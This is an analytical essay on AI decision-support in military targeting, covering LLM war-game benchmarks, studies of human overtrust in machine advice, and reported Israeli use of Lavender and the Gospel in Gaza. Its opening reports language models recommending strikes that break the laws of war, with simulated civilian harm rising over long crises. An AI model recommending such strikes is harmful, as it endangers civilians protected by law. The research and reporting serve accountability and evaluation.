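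Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, came closer to testing how models apply the law. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed identifying details and had legal experts annotate them. The dilemmas included human shields, objects with both civilian and military uses, and proportionality. The researchers scored separately whether each of nine models mentioned the relevant legal constraints and whether it recommended a lawful course of action. Separate scores are useful because a model may state the rule and then propose an attack that breaks it.

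The strongest commercial models maintained what Li and colleagues call functional compliance, while small models designed to run on field equipment had violation rates approaching 70%. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers compressed the models or removed information from the scenarios. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering reduced violations. The violation rates cover several legal constraints together, so they do not show how often a model misjudged proportionality. The results are still a reason not to test a large model in a data centre and then rely on a compressed one at the front.

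In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 make the decisions in 90 simulated multi-turn crises. The average simulated civilian casualty value of their strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. LLaMA averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini.

The rise suggests that a model's tolerance for harm can drift during a conflict, which single questions would not reveal. It does not prove that the later strikes were disproportionate, because the measure leaves out military advantage, which might also have grown as the crisis deepened. Drinkall does not claim to compare the models with objectively correct answers and notes that systems adapted for military use may behave differently. Several of the models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

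A better test of models' proportionality judgements would give them the full file on an attack and compare their answers with those of experienced commanders and lawyers who had judged the same attack independently. Where the experts disagreed, the test would have to record the disagreement instead of treating one answer as correct.

### Whether better forecasts spare civilians

The best argument for using software here is that it could improve forecasts. If the program had found all seven people in the house, the officer might have chosen the smaller bomb, waited or cancelled the strike. In her policy note for HCSS, Dorsey herself accepts that decision-support systems can sometimes help protect civilians, citing a 2022 study by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of the Center for Naval Analyses.

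A better forecast can also make a strike more likely. An officer who does not know whether a house is occupied may hold fire, but may go ahead after a report that only two civilians are inside. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) describes an era of "mass precision", in which faster targeting on a larger scale comes with a promise of accuracy. As with misidentified targets, total harm can rise even when each strike does less harm, because there are more strikes. Assessing whether the software reduced civilian harm would therefore require knowing how many of the strikes would have happened without it.

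### Relying on the forecast and relying on the verdict

An army can learn from a wrong forecast of civilian deaths if it investigates. Dorsey recommends measuring the same kinds of harm before and after an attack so that staff can compare them. If investigators on the ground found an average of two and a half people for every phone the program had counted, staff could raise its count for the house from two to five. Five would still be too low, but it would exceed the cut-off of three, so the decision would go to someone more senior.

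An officer can reasonably rely on a forecast with a record of this kind if the record comes from similar places and the information about the house is recent. He still has to ask whether anything he knows makes this house unusual, and whether a feasible check would improve the estimate.

No record of outcomes can show whether a machine was right to call a strike proportionate. If searchers found seven bodies after the machine forecast two deaths, they would know the forecast was wrong, but nothing in the rubble could show them whether two deaths would have been excessive. An army could measure how often the program agreed with its lawyers, and high agreement might make it useful for training or for catching oversights. But agreement would not mean that anyone had weighed the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage of the particular strike. Officers who rely on the machine's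 verdict have skipped the judgement that the law requires of them.

Officers could more safely use software to warn against strikes than to clear them. If a program warns that a strike looks excessive and the officer holds fire, he may lose a military opportunity, but he can ask a senior commander to look again. If the program clears the strike and he relies on that, a mistake may kill people before anyone else reviews the decision. Using software for warnings also carries a risk, because officers may come to treat the absence of a warning as clearance.

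Even a forecast involves some judgement about what matters, since somebody has to choose which harms to count. An officer who sees "2" on the screen needs to know whether that figure includes the injured, and whether it accounts for what would happen to the clinic next door if the bomb cut its power.

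## How do people respond to machine advice about targets?

How people respond to machine advice partly determines whether an officer asks where a figure on the screen came from. Researchers have used two disasters as examples of opposite mistakes. In 2003, Patriot missile crews in Iraq trusted their equipment too much, and in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes supposedly disbelieved theirs. The official investigations support the account of the Patriot crews better than that of the Vincennes.

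### Patriot crews in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, one British and one American, killing three crew members. The British aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at night. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, a battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* adds that a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose crew bombed a radar in response.

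Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the loss of the Tornado had no single cause. The battery had followed its rules for self-defence and misidentified the aircraft. The Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which should have shown that the aircraft was friendly by answering a coded radio query, had also failed.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the American defence secretary, found a deeper problem in how the army had set up the Patriot. The system's operating protocol was largely automatic, and instructors had trained the operators to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to inspect each object on the radar. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly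 aircraft to each enemy missile.

This is the base-rate problem again. Suppose the software detected every missile but misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. It would raise about 13 alarms in the whole campaign, and four of them would be false. An operator who trusted every alarm would fire at four friendly aircraft, even though the software classified 99.99% of friendly flights correctly.

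Operators who doubted an alarm also had little to check it against. The identification equipment performed very poorly across the coalition, as it had in many training exercises, and the batteries had weak connections to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters.

The same software did well at its intended job of stopping missiles. The batteries engaged all nine missiles, and the board counted eight clear successes and one probable success. Crews who were quicker to override the system might have let a missile through. The actual crews' level of trust was reasonable when many missiles were in the air, but far too high when many friendly aircraft were.

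It is less clear that the operators themselves showed automation bias. The board said that there was often too little data to establish exactly what went wrong, and the crews seem to have done roughly what they were trained to do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes organisational mistakes from those caused by an operator's psychology. If an army's procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the mistake is the organisation's, and choosing more sceptical operators would not correct it.

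### What Aegis showed the crew of the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing everyone on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

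The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He wrote that the Aegis combat system was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" and that this remained a matter for human judgement. Aegis tracked the aircraft and supplied accurate sensor data, but it did not identify it as an airliner.

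The crew's first mistake was to rely on a reading that probably came from a different aircraft. Shortly after Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used, a crew member detected a transponder signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced an F-14. The airliner was not sending that signal. The operator had pointed the equipment at the airport area and had to adjust its range by hand to follow the aircraft, so it may have picked up a military plane still near the runway. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre challenged the label.

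The crew also got the altitude wrong, although the sensors measured it correctly. The airliner was climbing, but when it was between 12 and 15 miles away, a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later. Three other people on watch also believed it was descending. The investigators could not tell whether they had reached that belief independently, and could not explain the error. Crowe suggested that the ship's large display should perhaps show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, which implies that the crew had no such indication in front of them.

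The crew trusted a misleading machine reading and failed to take in a correct one. This does not fit the usual definition of algorithm aversion, because Aegis had made no recommendation for them to reject.

Crowe thought that neither mistake decided the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would probably have acted the same way. The captain had less than five minutes to decide, was already fighting Iranian gunboats and had received no answer to his radio warnings. Crowe was hardly a neutral judge, since he had given the first public account of the incident. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he had described a plane diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation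 found that the plane was climbing, flying more slowly and inside the corridor.

His point about the default still matters. A crew that treats unknown aircraft as hostile needs positive evidence that an aircraft is civilian before holding fire, and accurate sensors may not provide any. Machine advice is only one influence on such a decision, and after an accident, investigators can rarely tell what the crew would have done without that advice.

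### Following advice about aircraft

Experiments can isolate the effect of advice by recording each person's answer before and after they receive it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this with 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were nationally representative, except in China and Russia, where they covered only adults in cities.

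Participants used a short guide to features such as tail shape to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised five times and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden. In the five easier rounds the picture still showed enough to work out the answer, while the five harder ones could hide a whole feature.

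After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their minds. The researchers told participants either that this adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or that it was still being tested, and they randomly varied whether its advice was right. In the control condition, about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

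Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how people's background in AI affected their willingness to switch. They measured background with an index that combined quiz questions about AI, exposure to the subject and practical experience. After advice from the algorithm, people with the least background switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

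The researchers interpret their results as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little are too impressed by it, and those who know a lot can judge when to use it.

The curve alone does not establish this, because switching is the right response when good advice corrects a wrong answer. The drop from 25% to 16% could mean that experts resisted bad advice or that they resisted all advice. Another result favours the first explanation. It covers people who had done badly in practice, and counts only the switches that corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. About half of these switches were corrections among those with the least AI background, rising to nearly 70% as background increased. However, the expert end of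 the curve includes few people, as only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

People's confidence in their own ability also affected how often they switched. Those who had failed every practice round switched more than 25% of the time after the algorithm's advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Perfect scorers were also more influenced by what they had heard about the algorithm's testing. They switched about 20% of the time if they had heard that it was well tested and 16% if they had heard that it was still being tested, while the weakest performers switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

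This is worrying for target identification, where people often cannot reliably judge their own skill. The participants knew their practice results because someone had told them, but an analyst who labels people as fighters may never find out which of her labels were wrong.

### Cadets compared with the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where anyone could have checked the algorithm's advice against the picture and the guide.

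| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to match wrong advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to match wrong advice, as a modelled share of rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to match correct advice, apparently as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

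The first two rows describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The algorithm gave wrong advice about half the time, so the public could have followed wrong advice in only about half of their 1,592 rounds. Dividing 143 by half of 1,592 gives 18%, very close to the modelled rate, and the same calculation for the cadets gives about 8%. The second row is more useful to an army that wants to know what happens when its software makes a mistake. Even those rates probably understate how often wrong advice leads people to abandon a right answer, because some participants had already made the same mistake as the algorithm and had nothing to change.

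The last row is much harder to interpret, and it is poor evidence that people are averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues treat it as a measure of algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But if half the advice was correct, the public's 718 rejections would be about 90% of its rounds with correct advice, which is hard to believe. The counts seem to include everyone who gave the right answer at the start and kept it when the algorithm agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

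The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is better supported, although its cause is uncertain. Skill may explain some of it, since people who know the answer have less need of advice, and the cadets got 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. But the difference between the groups remained when the model included practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, and none of those factors predicted who would follow wrong advice.

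Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but they don't claim to have proved it. The groups differed in other ways. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, who by then had had more exposure to AI tools. The cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, and earned a small amount of course credit.

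The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they had heard that the adviser was fully tested. The description made little difference to the young members of the public. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, since someone with good judgement should give more weight to a tested system. But the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, because the researchers had randomised its answers in the same way. A supplier's statement that a system has passed extensive tests could mislead an officer in the same way, especially if those tests took place in another country or with different kinds of targets.

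When asked about AI in general, cadets were more convinced of its benefits than the public was, but less inclined to think it more accurate than humans. Kahn and colleagues cite similar findings by Paul Lushenko, including a 2025 survey experiment in the US military and earlier work on cadets with Robert Sparrow. In their summary, some military respondents trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight. These attitudes are encouraging, but someone can sincerely favour careful oversight and still accept a recommendation when they have only seconds to decide.

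None of this shows how officers treat a machine's claim that a person is a fighter. Participants could identify an aircraft by its fixed shape, using a guide that gave the right answer, but no visible feature settles whether a person has a continuous combat function. No lives depended on the survey answers, and the participants worked alone, without a commander waiting for a list of targets. The cadets had not yet served as officers and may make different choices after years in a unit whose procedures reward speed.

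### Simulated decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) made the consequences more vivid by telling participants that they were operating an armed drone and reminding them that mistakes could kill children.

In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight greyscale pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each picture marked the place as containing either enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could keep or change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible. Participants did not know that its opinions were random, and nobody told them during the simulation which answers were right.

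| | 135 people in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before hearing from the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the corresponding decision about firing | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In both experiments, people switched to the robot's answer in most disagreements. This reduced their accuracy so much because their first answers were usually right. If someone is right 72% of the time and a robot contradicts them at random, the robot is wrong in about 72% of those disagreements. Online participants ended up less accurate than chance.

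The switching rate looks far higher in the drone experiments than in the aircraft survey, but much of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. Holbrook and colleagues reported how often people changed their minds when the robot disagreed. Horowitz and Kahn's 23% covers all rounds with advice, including those in which the adviser agreed and people had no reason to switch. If the advice contradicted people about half the time and they hardly ever switched after agreement, they switched in roughly 46% of disagreements. That is still lower than in the drone experiments, but much closer.

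Uncertainty seems to explain much of the deference. In the laboratory, people who changed their identification had rated their initial confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept it. People who thought the robot more intelligent were also more likely to defer to it. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at an average of 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.9, although the robot had never shown that it could do the task.

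The machine's appearance made little difference. A life-size humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen. In the online experiment, participants changed their identifications in about 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65% of those with a plain machine that communicated through a text box. Making a targeting program look less human would probably not be enough to prevent overtrust.

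The experiments show how readily people assume that a machine is competent without evidence. Participants were struggling with a difficult memory test, and they might reasonably have assumed that researchers would give them a robot that worked. Someone who is 50% sure should follow an adviser who is right 80% of the time, but participants had no evidence that the robot was that good, and its frequent disagreement could have made them suspicious. The experiments are weaker evidence of what happens when a user has worked with a system for months and has seen reliable reports of its errors.

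Participants were less likely to reverse an identification if they had first thought the place contained civilians. This is hopeful, because it suggests that people need more persuading to kill than to hold fire. It also means that a single rate for following wrong advice can obscure a difference that matters in war. An officer who wrongly accepts the label "civilian" loses a military opportunity and may endanger his own troops, while one who wrongly accepts "fighter" may kill someone the law protects. The aircraft studies counted both mistakes together.

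The robot also influenced people when it agreed with them. They kept their answers in about 98% of those cases, and their confidence rose by about 16 points on the 100-point scale, even though the agreement was random and gave them no reason to be more confident. In a targeting cell, an analyst who already suspects a man might feel that a matching score confirms her suspicion, even if she and the program relied on the same misleading phone records. Counting how often she overruled the program would not reveal this effect, because it occurs when they agree.

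Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble military target identification. Real analysts have more information than a half-remembered symbol, and they usually work with others. The experiments are most relevant where the evidence is ambiguous and the outcome stays unknown, as in many decisions about who is a fighter.

### Why better machines may get less scrutiny

The advice in these experiments was no better than chance, and armies hope to field systems that are right far more often. However, a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

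A likely reason is that checking a very accurate aid seldom finds a mistake. Suppose an analyst spends five minutes on each recommendation. If one in five is wrong, she has a chance to catch a mistake every 25 minutes on average, but if one in a hundred is wrong, the average gap is more than eight hours. After a week in which almost every check has confirmed the machine's answer, she may start to skim the files. She has also seen too few failures to learn what they look like. When an aid performs badly on some days, its mistakes regularly remind her to pay attention.

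An analyst who checks a more accurate aid less carefully may accept a larger share of its mistakes but still make fewer errors overall. If a poor aid makes 20 mistakes in 100 recommendations and she catches 15, five remain. If a better aid makes four in 100 and she catches only one, three remain.

Making the software more accurate can also lead to more errors overall. Suppose the machine makes four mistakes per hundred assessments and the analyst catches three, leaving one. Engineers then reduce the machine's mistakes to three, but the improvement makes the analyst complacent and she catches only one, leaving two. These numbers are invented, but they show how a test of the software alone could record an improvement while the software and analyst together got worse. To find out whether this was happening, an army would have to test them together, with enough machine errors to measure how many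 the analyst misses.

Checking a more accurate aid less closely is not in itself automation bias. A user might reasonably stop checking film recommendations altogether, but a remaining mistake in a strike may kill a civilian. An aid's accuracy can therefore justify doubting it less, but not skipping a feasible check.

The danger is greatest when analysts keep the same habits after conditions change. Maven's recognition models, for example, reportedly did much worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan. An analyst who had learned in Afghanistan how much to trust them would quickly have needed to trust them less, and the display might have given her no reason to. The Patriot crews faced a similar problem when they applied habits suited to missile attacks in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

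Long experience with an accurate aid may also affect what people do when it gives no advice. Psychologists call following wrong advice an error of commission, and failing to act because the machine raised no alert an error of omission. For example, if a program has correctly warned of civilians in every occupied house for a month, an officer may assume that a house with no warning is empty. The experiments do not show how often people would miss civilians that the machine had also missed, because participants in the cadet study who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answer, and the robot in the drone experiments gave an opinion in every trial.

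## What is known about reliance on machine-generated targets in Gaza?

Israeli intelligence officers have described pressure from commanders who kept demanding more targets during the Gaza war, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 that killed around 1,200 people in Israel. Experiments cannot reproduce this pressure. The officers say the army relied on Lavender, which marks people, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which marks buildings and other sites.

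Much of the evidence is anonymous. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reports the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) uses testimony from the same six people, so it does not independently confirm their accounts. The Washington Post published a second investigation, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), that December. The newspaper obtained documents and interviewed more than a dozen people, many of them also unnamed, some of whom may have spoken to Abraham too.

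The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) prints in full one of the military's on-the-record statements.

### What the systems produce

The Israeli military's use of the Gospel is well documented because the military publicized it. In November 2023, it announced that the system had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported a month later that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in all. It also reported the military's claim that the Gospel reduced civilian casualties, but the military's announcements provide no evidence for that claim.

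How the Gospel works is less certain. According to unnamed sources in The Washington Post, hundreds of algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media to produce coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other military targets. One program looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a target bank. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* described the military as unlikely to have a system as sophisticated and autonomous as early reports suggested. A later RUSI article acknowledged that reports about Lavender had challenged many assumptions.

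The nature of Lavender is disputed. Abraham's sources say it learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and then rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Three people gave The Washington Post a similar description and said a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

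The Israeli military told The Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said the database was not a list of people it could attack.

A 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University casts doubt on part of this denial. The speaker headed the data science centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In footage that Abraham obtained, the speaker described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said the unit had used it in Gaza in 2021. He said his staff ranked the results and chose a threshold, but people made the decisions. The lecture is evidence that the unit had such a tool before the war, but not of how officers used it once the war began.

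### Three accounts of the same practices

| | Abraham's sources | The Washington Post's sources | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|---|
| People marked by Lavender | Up to 37,000 | No total | Denies that a kill list exists |
| Lavender's accuracy | 90% in a sample of several hundred | No figure | No figure |
| Review of each target | About 20 seconds, to check that the target was male | Three minutes to five hours, but at times only a check that the target was male, or no check | An analyst must examine every target independently |
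| Civilian deaths allowed for one junior militant | 15 or 20, at one point five | About 15 | Commanders assess every strike individually |

The claims in the first two columns come from unnamed people, except for the Post's figure of 15, which comes from Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony. The military disputes the claims about a kill list, review and casualty allowances.

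Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that reviewers had only seconds to check a target were probably wrong. Citing the Post, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. The Post's reporting supports their claim about commanders better than their doubt about the early reports, because the range it gives for review times, three minutes to five hours, covers recommendations from the Gospel as well as Lavender. The Post also reports that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration.

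Abraham's sources also attribute the haste to policy. An officer he calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, because the army required him to check only that the target was a man. If so, commanders' choices caused the hurried review, and the two are not competing explanations.

Automation bias is therefore a poor label for much of what these officers describe, as it may be for the Patriot crews of 2003. In an experiment by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, and the researchers found no automation bias. People who are less willing to act on a system's information might still approve the strikes if their unit treated Lavender's list as an order, as Abraham's sources say theirs did.

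The military's statement about independent examination describes its directives. Some units could have skipped an examination that the directives required, so both the military and its critics could be partly right. Six officers' accounts are also too few to establish how common the practice was across the army.

Senior commanders may not have known when they were relying on a machine. According to The Washington Post, the reports they received did not distinguish algorithmic findings from human ones, although an analyst could view the underlying information. The distinction mattered because an internal audit had found that some Arabic-language tools misinterpreted slang.

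One soldier told the Post that his unit used facial recognition to match people in their homes with photographs of Hamas members. The matches seemed accurate, but they could not show whether these people were still active members, and some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed this.

### What a 10% error rate would mean

According to Abraham's sources, about two weeks into the war officers became free to adopt Lavender's lists without further investigation. By then, intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people the program had marked and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The figure therefore estimates precision, the share of marks that are correct. The military's statement does not mention such a test.

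If the error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. If the staff had checked 300 people, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000. No public record shows how many of the marked people the army attacked.

Three other problems could make the true rate much worse:

- "Affiliated with Hamas" is broader than being a lawful target. One source said the training data included civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct result.
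- The threshold moved. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower scores, and that the looser settings brought in police officers and civil defence staff. The list reached 37,000 at its peak, perhaps at a looser setting than the one the staff had tested.
- Lavender's user might find the wrong man through the right man's phone. B. said most mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. A sample that checked only whether the named person belonged to Hamas would miss these errors.

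Checking the target's sex could catch few of these errors. B. said it took little time to tell a man's voice from a woman's. Listening might reveal that a target had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his brother.

Pre-war estimates of Hamas's size give another reason to doubt the 90% figure. The Guardian reports American and Israeli estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 people in its military wing. Even if Lavender had correctly marked all 30,000, they would have made up only 81% of a list of 37,000, and the 90% figure requires 33,300 correct marks. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for some of the difference, and the estimates may have been too low. But if the estimates were about right, the 90% figure also requires that the program missed very few fighters.

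One of Abraham's sources defended the practice by saying that officers did not know whether the machine was right about a particular person, but knew that "statistically it's fine". However, the duty to verify applies to each target, and an accuracy rate for the whole list cannot show whether a feasible check would have cleared a particular man. Another source said there was no time to investigate junior militants. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. If all of them had worked on Lavender's list for eight hours a day, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 people in just over two weeks. This comparison is rough because the soldiers had other work. Abraham's sources also said that the army often attacked these men at home at night, when they were not fighting, which weakens the argument that the attacks were too urgent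 to allow checks.

B. also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The worry about grieving soldiers is reasonable, but the slower process the army used in earlier wars would also have addressed it, by making officers cross-check evidence about each person.

### Who was in the house

Abraham's sources say that a program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked marked people and alerted officers when they entered their family homes. The alert could be hours old when the bomb fell. One source told +972 Magazine about a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family before the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a house when the target was not there. Even if Lavender had classified such a man correctly, the strike would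 have killed only people whom nobody had meant to target.

The same sources say software estimated the number of civilians in a house from how many people lived there before the war and the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. A soldier told The Washington Post that his unit used a similar method to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It estimated occupancy by comparing the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower with the district's usual population. If the result was 25% or less, the display turned green and a commander could consider bombing.

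Suppose eight people lived in a house before the war and phone data suggest that a quarter of the district's residents remain. The estimate for the house would be two people. If the family stayed and took in eight displaced relatives, there are 16. Phones without power would also make the district estimate too low.

Phone-based population estimates are documented. Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha told the New York Times in October 2023 that a system tracking the evacuation was not "100 percent perfect" but was good enough to inform a decision. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined an evacuation monitoring tool using material the military put online, apparently by mistake. Only unnamed sources say that units applied averages from these estimates to individual houses. The military told The Guardian that it combines various methods and sources of intelligence to make its estimates as accurate as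 circumstances allow.

### How many civilian deaths the army accepted

Two of Abraham's sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. B. said the limit fell from 15 to five after a week and later rose again. The sources said the army several times authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander. One source told +972 Magazine that the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander.

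Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told The Washington Post on the record that in 2014 the acceptable number of civilian deaths in a strike on a high-level militant was one. Peter Gersten, an American general, said in 2021 that in the campaign against Islamic State the number for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. These accounts make the limits alleged in Gaza look exceptional, but they do not confirm them.

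An army can lawfully use a fixed cut-off to decide who must approve a strike, but Abraham's sources allege that the Israeli army applied one number to all junior suspects without weighing each man's importance. Sarah Harrison, a former lawyer at the US Department of Defense, told The Guardian that 15 deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but that an army cannot set a tolerable number for a whole category of targets. The Israeli military denies having such a practice. It says it assesses the military advantage and expected harm of every strike and does not attack when the harm would be excessive.

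### Misidentification, casualty limits or the number of targets

Critics have called Lavender a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine", according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). That phrase focuses on the machine, although its errors may not have caused most of the harm.

Suppose an army attacks 1,000 people in their homes, identifies 90% of them correctly and kills five civilian bystanders in each strike. About 5,100 civilians die, including the 100 people it misidentified. Perfect identification would prevent 100 strikes and save 600 civilians, about 12% of the total. Halving the number of bystanders killed per strike would save 2,500, and halving the number of strikes would save 2,550. If each strike killed 15 bystanders, perfect identification would prevent about 11% of civilian deaths.

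All of these numbers are invented except the reported error rate. If the true error rate was 40%, perfect identification would have prevented 44% of the civilian deaths in the first example. But at the reported rate, the casualty limits and the number of targets seem to matter more than misidentification.

According to Abraham, the army had previously reserved strikes on people in their homes for senior commanders, but after 7 October it extended them to every member of Hamas's military wing. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, so it needed a program such as Lavender to find them. People set the policy, but the army could hardly have carried it out on this scale without such a program.

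The army's former chief of staff, Aviv Kohavi, has said publicly that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine generated 100 a day. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that the capacity to produce so many targets weakens restraint. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often left targets alone simply because they could not find or strike them all.

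AP (2025) found in internal company records that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the October attack. This figure does not show how many targets the AI helped to produce.

Israel might have bombed Gaza just as heavily without these systems. One of Abraham's sources considered strikes on junior militants more ethical than destroying evacuated high-rises for deterrence. This suggests that if fewer people had been listed as targets, Israel could have carried out more strikes of other kinds. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, told The Washington Post that finding enemy forces faster shortens a war and reduces casualties. Shereshevsky treats the systems' effect on total destruction as an open empirical question.

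### Why no outsider can settle this yet

RUSI points out that outsiders cannot fully check the reported claims without access to the military's systems. They would need Lavender's scores and thresholds on particular dates, the results of the sample, and records of what reviewers examined before each strike. Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval, so insiders who speak to reporters have good reason to stay anonymous. Their anonymity makes it hard to assess how much each of them saw.

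Casualty records do not show which strikes began with Lavender, or whether the intended targets were fighters. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 45,000 deaths by December 2024, more than half of them women and children, but it does not separate civilians from combatants, and the Israeli military disputes its data. UN figures that Abraham cites show that 6,120 of those killed in the first month belonged to only 1,340 families, which fits the accounts of strikes on homes.

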